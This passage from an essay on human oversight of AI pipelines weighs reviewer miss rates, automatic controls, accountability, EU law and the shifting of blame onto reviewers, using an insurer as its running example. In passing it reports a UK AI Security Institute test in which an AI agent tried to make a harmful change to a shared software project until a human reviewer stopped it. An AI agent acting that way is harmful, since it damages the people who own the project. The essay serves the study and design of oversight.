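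GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate alone and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5%, a difference of 0.3 points. To qualify at the target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. At 1,000 items a day and 2.5 minutes each, that is a difference of four hours of reviewing. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If *a* is the accuracy of the answers that skip review, *v* the share that skips it and *h* the reviewers' success rate, overall reliability is

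*va* + (1 − *v*)*h*.

About 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's, according to a calculation from the published results. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and qualified only when people reviewed everything.

No reviewers took part, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, and they acknowledge that low-confidence cases may be harder than average. If reviewers resolved only 70%, GPT-5.4 and its reviewers would reach about 75%, below the target, while Sonnet 5 and its reviewers would still reach about 80%. An insurer that chooses a model by how much review it requires needs to measure how often its own reviewers resolve the cases they would receive.

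Routing staff only to flagged items also leaves errors the AI missed uncorrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in a US food-aid programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also carried out ordinary reviews of the rest. Ordinary reviews could catch errors the AI had missed, but nobody looked at flagged cases again, so any errors staff failed to correct there remained. Moving staff to flagged items therefore makes it more important that they correct the errors in them.

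### Replacing routine approval with automatic controls

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argues that companies should stop relying on people to approve every action an agent takes. Hembree (2026) quotes him from an interview with the technology news site The Register in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*. Brandwine compares approvers to emergency room staff who run to every alarm on their first day, learn that most are false, and eventually stop responding. He expects the same decline in anyone who has to approve agents' actions repeatedly.

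Amazon's alternative is what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automatic controls limit what it can do, and the logs record which employee it was acting for. If an agent writes a script that causes an outage, the employee who deployed it is responsible, even though nobody approved the script. People stay accountable, but they exercise control when they set the agent's permissions, not at every step.

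The best argument for this position is that boredom does not affect software. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people refused fewer of them late in a session, while the automatic check blocked them at a steady rate. Software can also catch failures that a tired reader would overlook. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A fixed rule could block every such answer.

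For the 95 failed runs annotated in full, the controls judged most likely to address the errors included independent judges that read the ignored evidence, task terms fixed at the start, and fresh checks of the agent's beliefs against its environment. These judgements were based on the logs, and nobody tested whether the controls worked or how often they would have stopped a correct run.

Brandwine gives no error rates either, and Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest, since customers can run far more agents if people do not have to approve each action. Brandwine may still be right about repetitive approval, but an insurer should test an automatic control as it would test a reviewer. The control has its own miss rate and false rejection rate, so the break-even rule applies to it too.

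### Keeping people and rebuilding their conditions

Mitchell and colleagues accept most of this diagnosis but draw the opposite conclusion. Developers build agents for tasks nobody has specified in advance, so they cannot list every sequence of actions or every way the agent could fail. Testing an agent over many steps is also expensive, and few organisations that use one can afford to test it thoroughly. Somebody therefore has to judge what the agent does while it runs, and Mitchell and colleagues want developers to take that person's needs as seriously as the agent's capability.

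On this view, poor results from a badly designed check do not prove that people cannot check. Even a capable reviewer will miss errors if she has 29 seconds and a summary that hides the documents. Better conditions can also cost little compared with the losses. Lengthening a review from 29 seconds to 2.5 minutes costs the insurer another $1.34 per claim. On the larger claims, each percentage point off the miss rate saves 60 cents, so the longer review pays for itself if it lowers the rate by a little more than two points. On claims under $200, it would have to lower the rate by about 50 points.

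The position lacks evidence that better conditions reduce misses by enough in a given workplace. Mitchell and colleagues themselves observe that people rarely ask whether effective oversight of a particular system is possible. Some checks will fail under any conditions, for instance when the AI detects patterns in an image that no human can see. An insurer can find out whether better conditions help its own reviewers enough by changing those conditions for a few weeks and measuring the miss rate before and after the change.

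### Accountability, appeal and unforeseen cases

Some reasons for keeping a person have little to do with average accuracy. An AI may work well for months and then fail in an unexpected way. For example, the better AI in the break-even example is wrong 0.5% of the time, but it might be wrong 30% of the time on some days. If losses are equal and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the check reduces the average loss when more than about one day in 32 is like this.

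A reviewer can also object to something that no rule prohibits. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a human reviewer stopped a harmful change that an AI agent was trying to make to a shared software project. No calculation based on past errors would have included a case like that. But people do not reliably notice the unexpected, and most physicians in the heart-sound study did not mention that their AI had begun to fail. This argument supports keeping some alert and well-informed people in the pipeline more than it supports having them approve every routine item.

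Appeals need a person for a different reason. A claimant whom the insurer has refused can supply facts missing from the file and has a strong motive to find any mistake, so the person who hears the appeal has better evidence than a routine reviewer. That person also has far fewer cases to read. But appeals bring up only the errors that hurt claimants, so the insurer still needs another way to find overpayments. Some people with a good case also won't appeal, because they are ill, busy or unaware that they can.

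Accountability is a reason to keep a person even when she does not improve the output. Fuqua makes this point about regulated work and adds that her review can lose part of the model's advantage. An organisation may reasonably accept that loss so that a named employee can explain and correct a decision. To do that, she must know why the pipeline reached the decision and have the power to change it.

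### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also stay alert to automation bias.

Companies do not have to comply with it yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A company that builds a high-risk pipeline now will probably still be running it when the duties take effect, so it makes sense to design the human check with these abilities in mind.

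In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin objects that laws of this kind require oversight without ensuring that people can provide it. This objection is only partly fair to Article 14, which lists what an overseer must be able to do. But a company can give its staff an override button and a warning about automation bias without measuring whether they ever catch an error.

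Green found that people generally could not do what government oversight policies asked of them, and worries that agencies may adopt flawed algorithms because a person will have the last word. If that person cannot correct the algorithm's mistakes, the policy makes the system look acceptable without making it safer. Green wants agencies to first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

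His objection is strongest where the system itself is in doubt, such as a model that scores people on traits it cannot measure, because a reviewer cannot fix such a model by correcting individual cases. The objection is weaker for a claims model with a known error rate and a reviewer whose miss rate the insurer has tested. A rule requiring such tests would address much of his concern.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

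A company might also keep a reviewer mainly so that someone else takes the blame when things go wrong. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge" and a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to Hembree, IBM has warned that keeping humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

Htin's main example is the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving Uber test car had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, was streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver's conduct was hard to defend, but Uber had chosen to rely on the driver's vigilance, and research on vigilance predicts such lapses when someone has to watch a machine that almost never needs intervention.

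Social workers who overrule a predictive risk score can be accused of ignoring the data if a child is harmed, but if they follow a biased score, they are responsible for applying it. A claims reviewer who could be blamed for either decision has a reason to choose the one that is easier to defend, which may not be the right one.

American courts often judge negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is at fault for omitting a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The break-even rule is similar but counts only the harm the precaution would prevent. If a reviewer cannot see the errors, her miss rate is close to 100% and her check prevents almost no harm. Htin argues that courts should then look to the company that designed her job and the developer that supplied the system, though this is not settled law.

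Brandwine's arrangement puts responsibility on the employee who deploys the agent, and that employee at least chooses what the agent may do. But it can create a new crumple zone if managers set the deadline and the permissions, and the employee only starts the agent. In either arrangement, the organisation can write down before any accident what the responsible person can see, refuse and reverse. If an error lies outside those limits, whoever set them is responsible.

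### A decision procedure

A designer can work through the decision in four steps.

1. Estimate what a missed error and a false rejection cost, on average and at worst. If the organisation could absorb the worst case, the break-even rule is a sound guide. If the worst case is a death or a bankruptcy, an average is not enough, and the organisation should also set a limit on how often it may happen.
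2. Find out whether anyone can reverse the action, and how soon they would have to notice the mistake. People can check reversible actions afterwards, from a sample or on appeal. A check on an irreversible action has to come first.
3. Divide the available reviewing time by the number of items. If the result is less than a proper check takes, shorten the queue with fixed rules and risk scores before judging the reviewers.
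4. Measure the miss rate and the false rejection rate with seeded errors and known correct items, under the conditions that will apply in practice. Use the upper end of the likely range, and compare it with both the break-even miss rate and the highest rate the organisation can tolerate.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The miss rate is below both limits | Keep the check and go on testing it |
| The check pays, but too many errors still get through | Keep it, improve its conditions and add a control that does not share its blind spots |
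| The check does not pay, and errors are cheap or reversible | Remove it, audit a random sample and offer appeals |
| Software catches the same errors more cheaply | Move people to exceptions, appeals and audits |
| Errors are serious and irreversible, and no combination of controls catches enough | Do not let the system act |

The last row matters because removing a bad check does not make a dangerous action safe. If the insurer's reviewers missed 60% of the errors in large cash settlements and no other check caught those errors, the insurer should have staff assess these settlements without the model until it finds a better control.

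An organisation can remove a check in stages. The insurer might stop reviewing a random tenth of one kind of claim and have staff assess those claims later from the documents. This would show how many errors the reviewers had been stopping, and how many correct claims they had been sending back. After removing the check, the insurer should keep auditing a small random sample so that it still knows the model's error rate. If that rate rose above the break-even point, the insurer would need reviewers again, so it should choose them in advance and keep them in practice.
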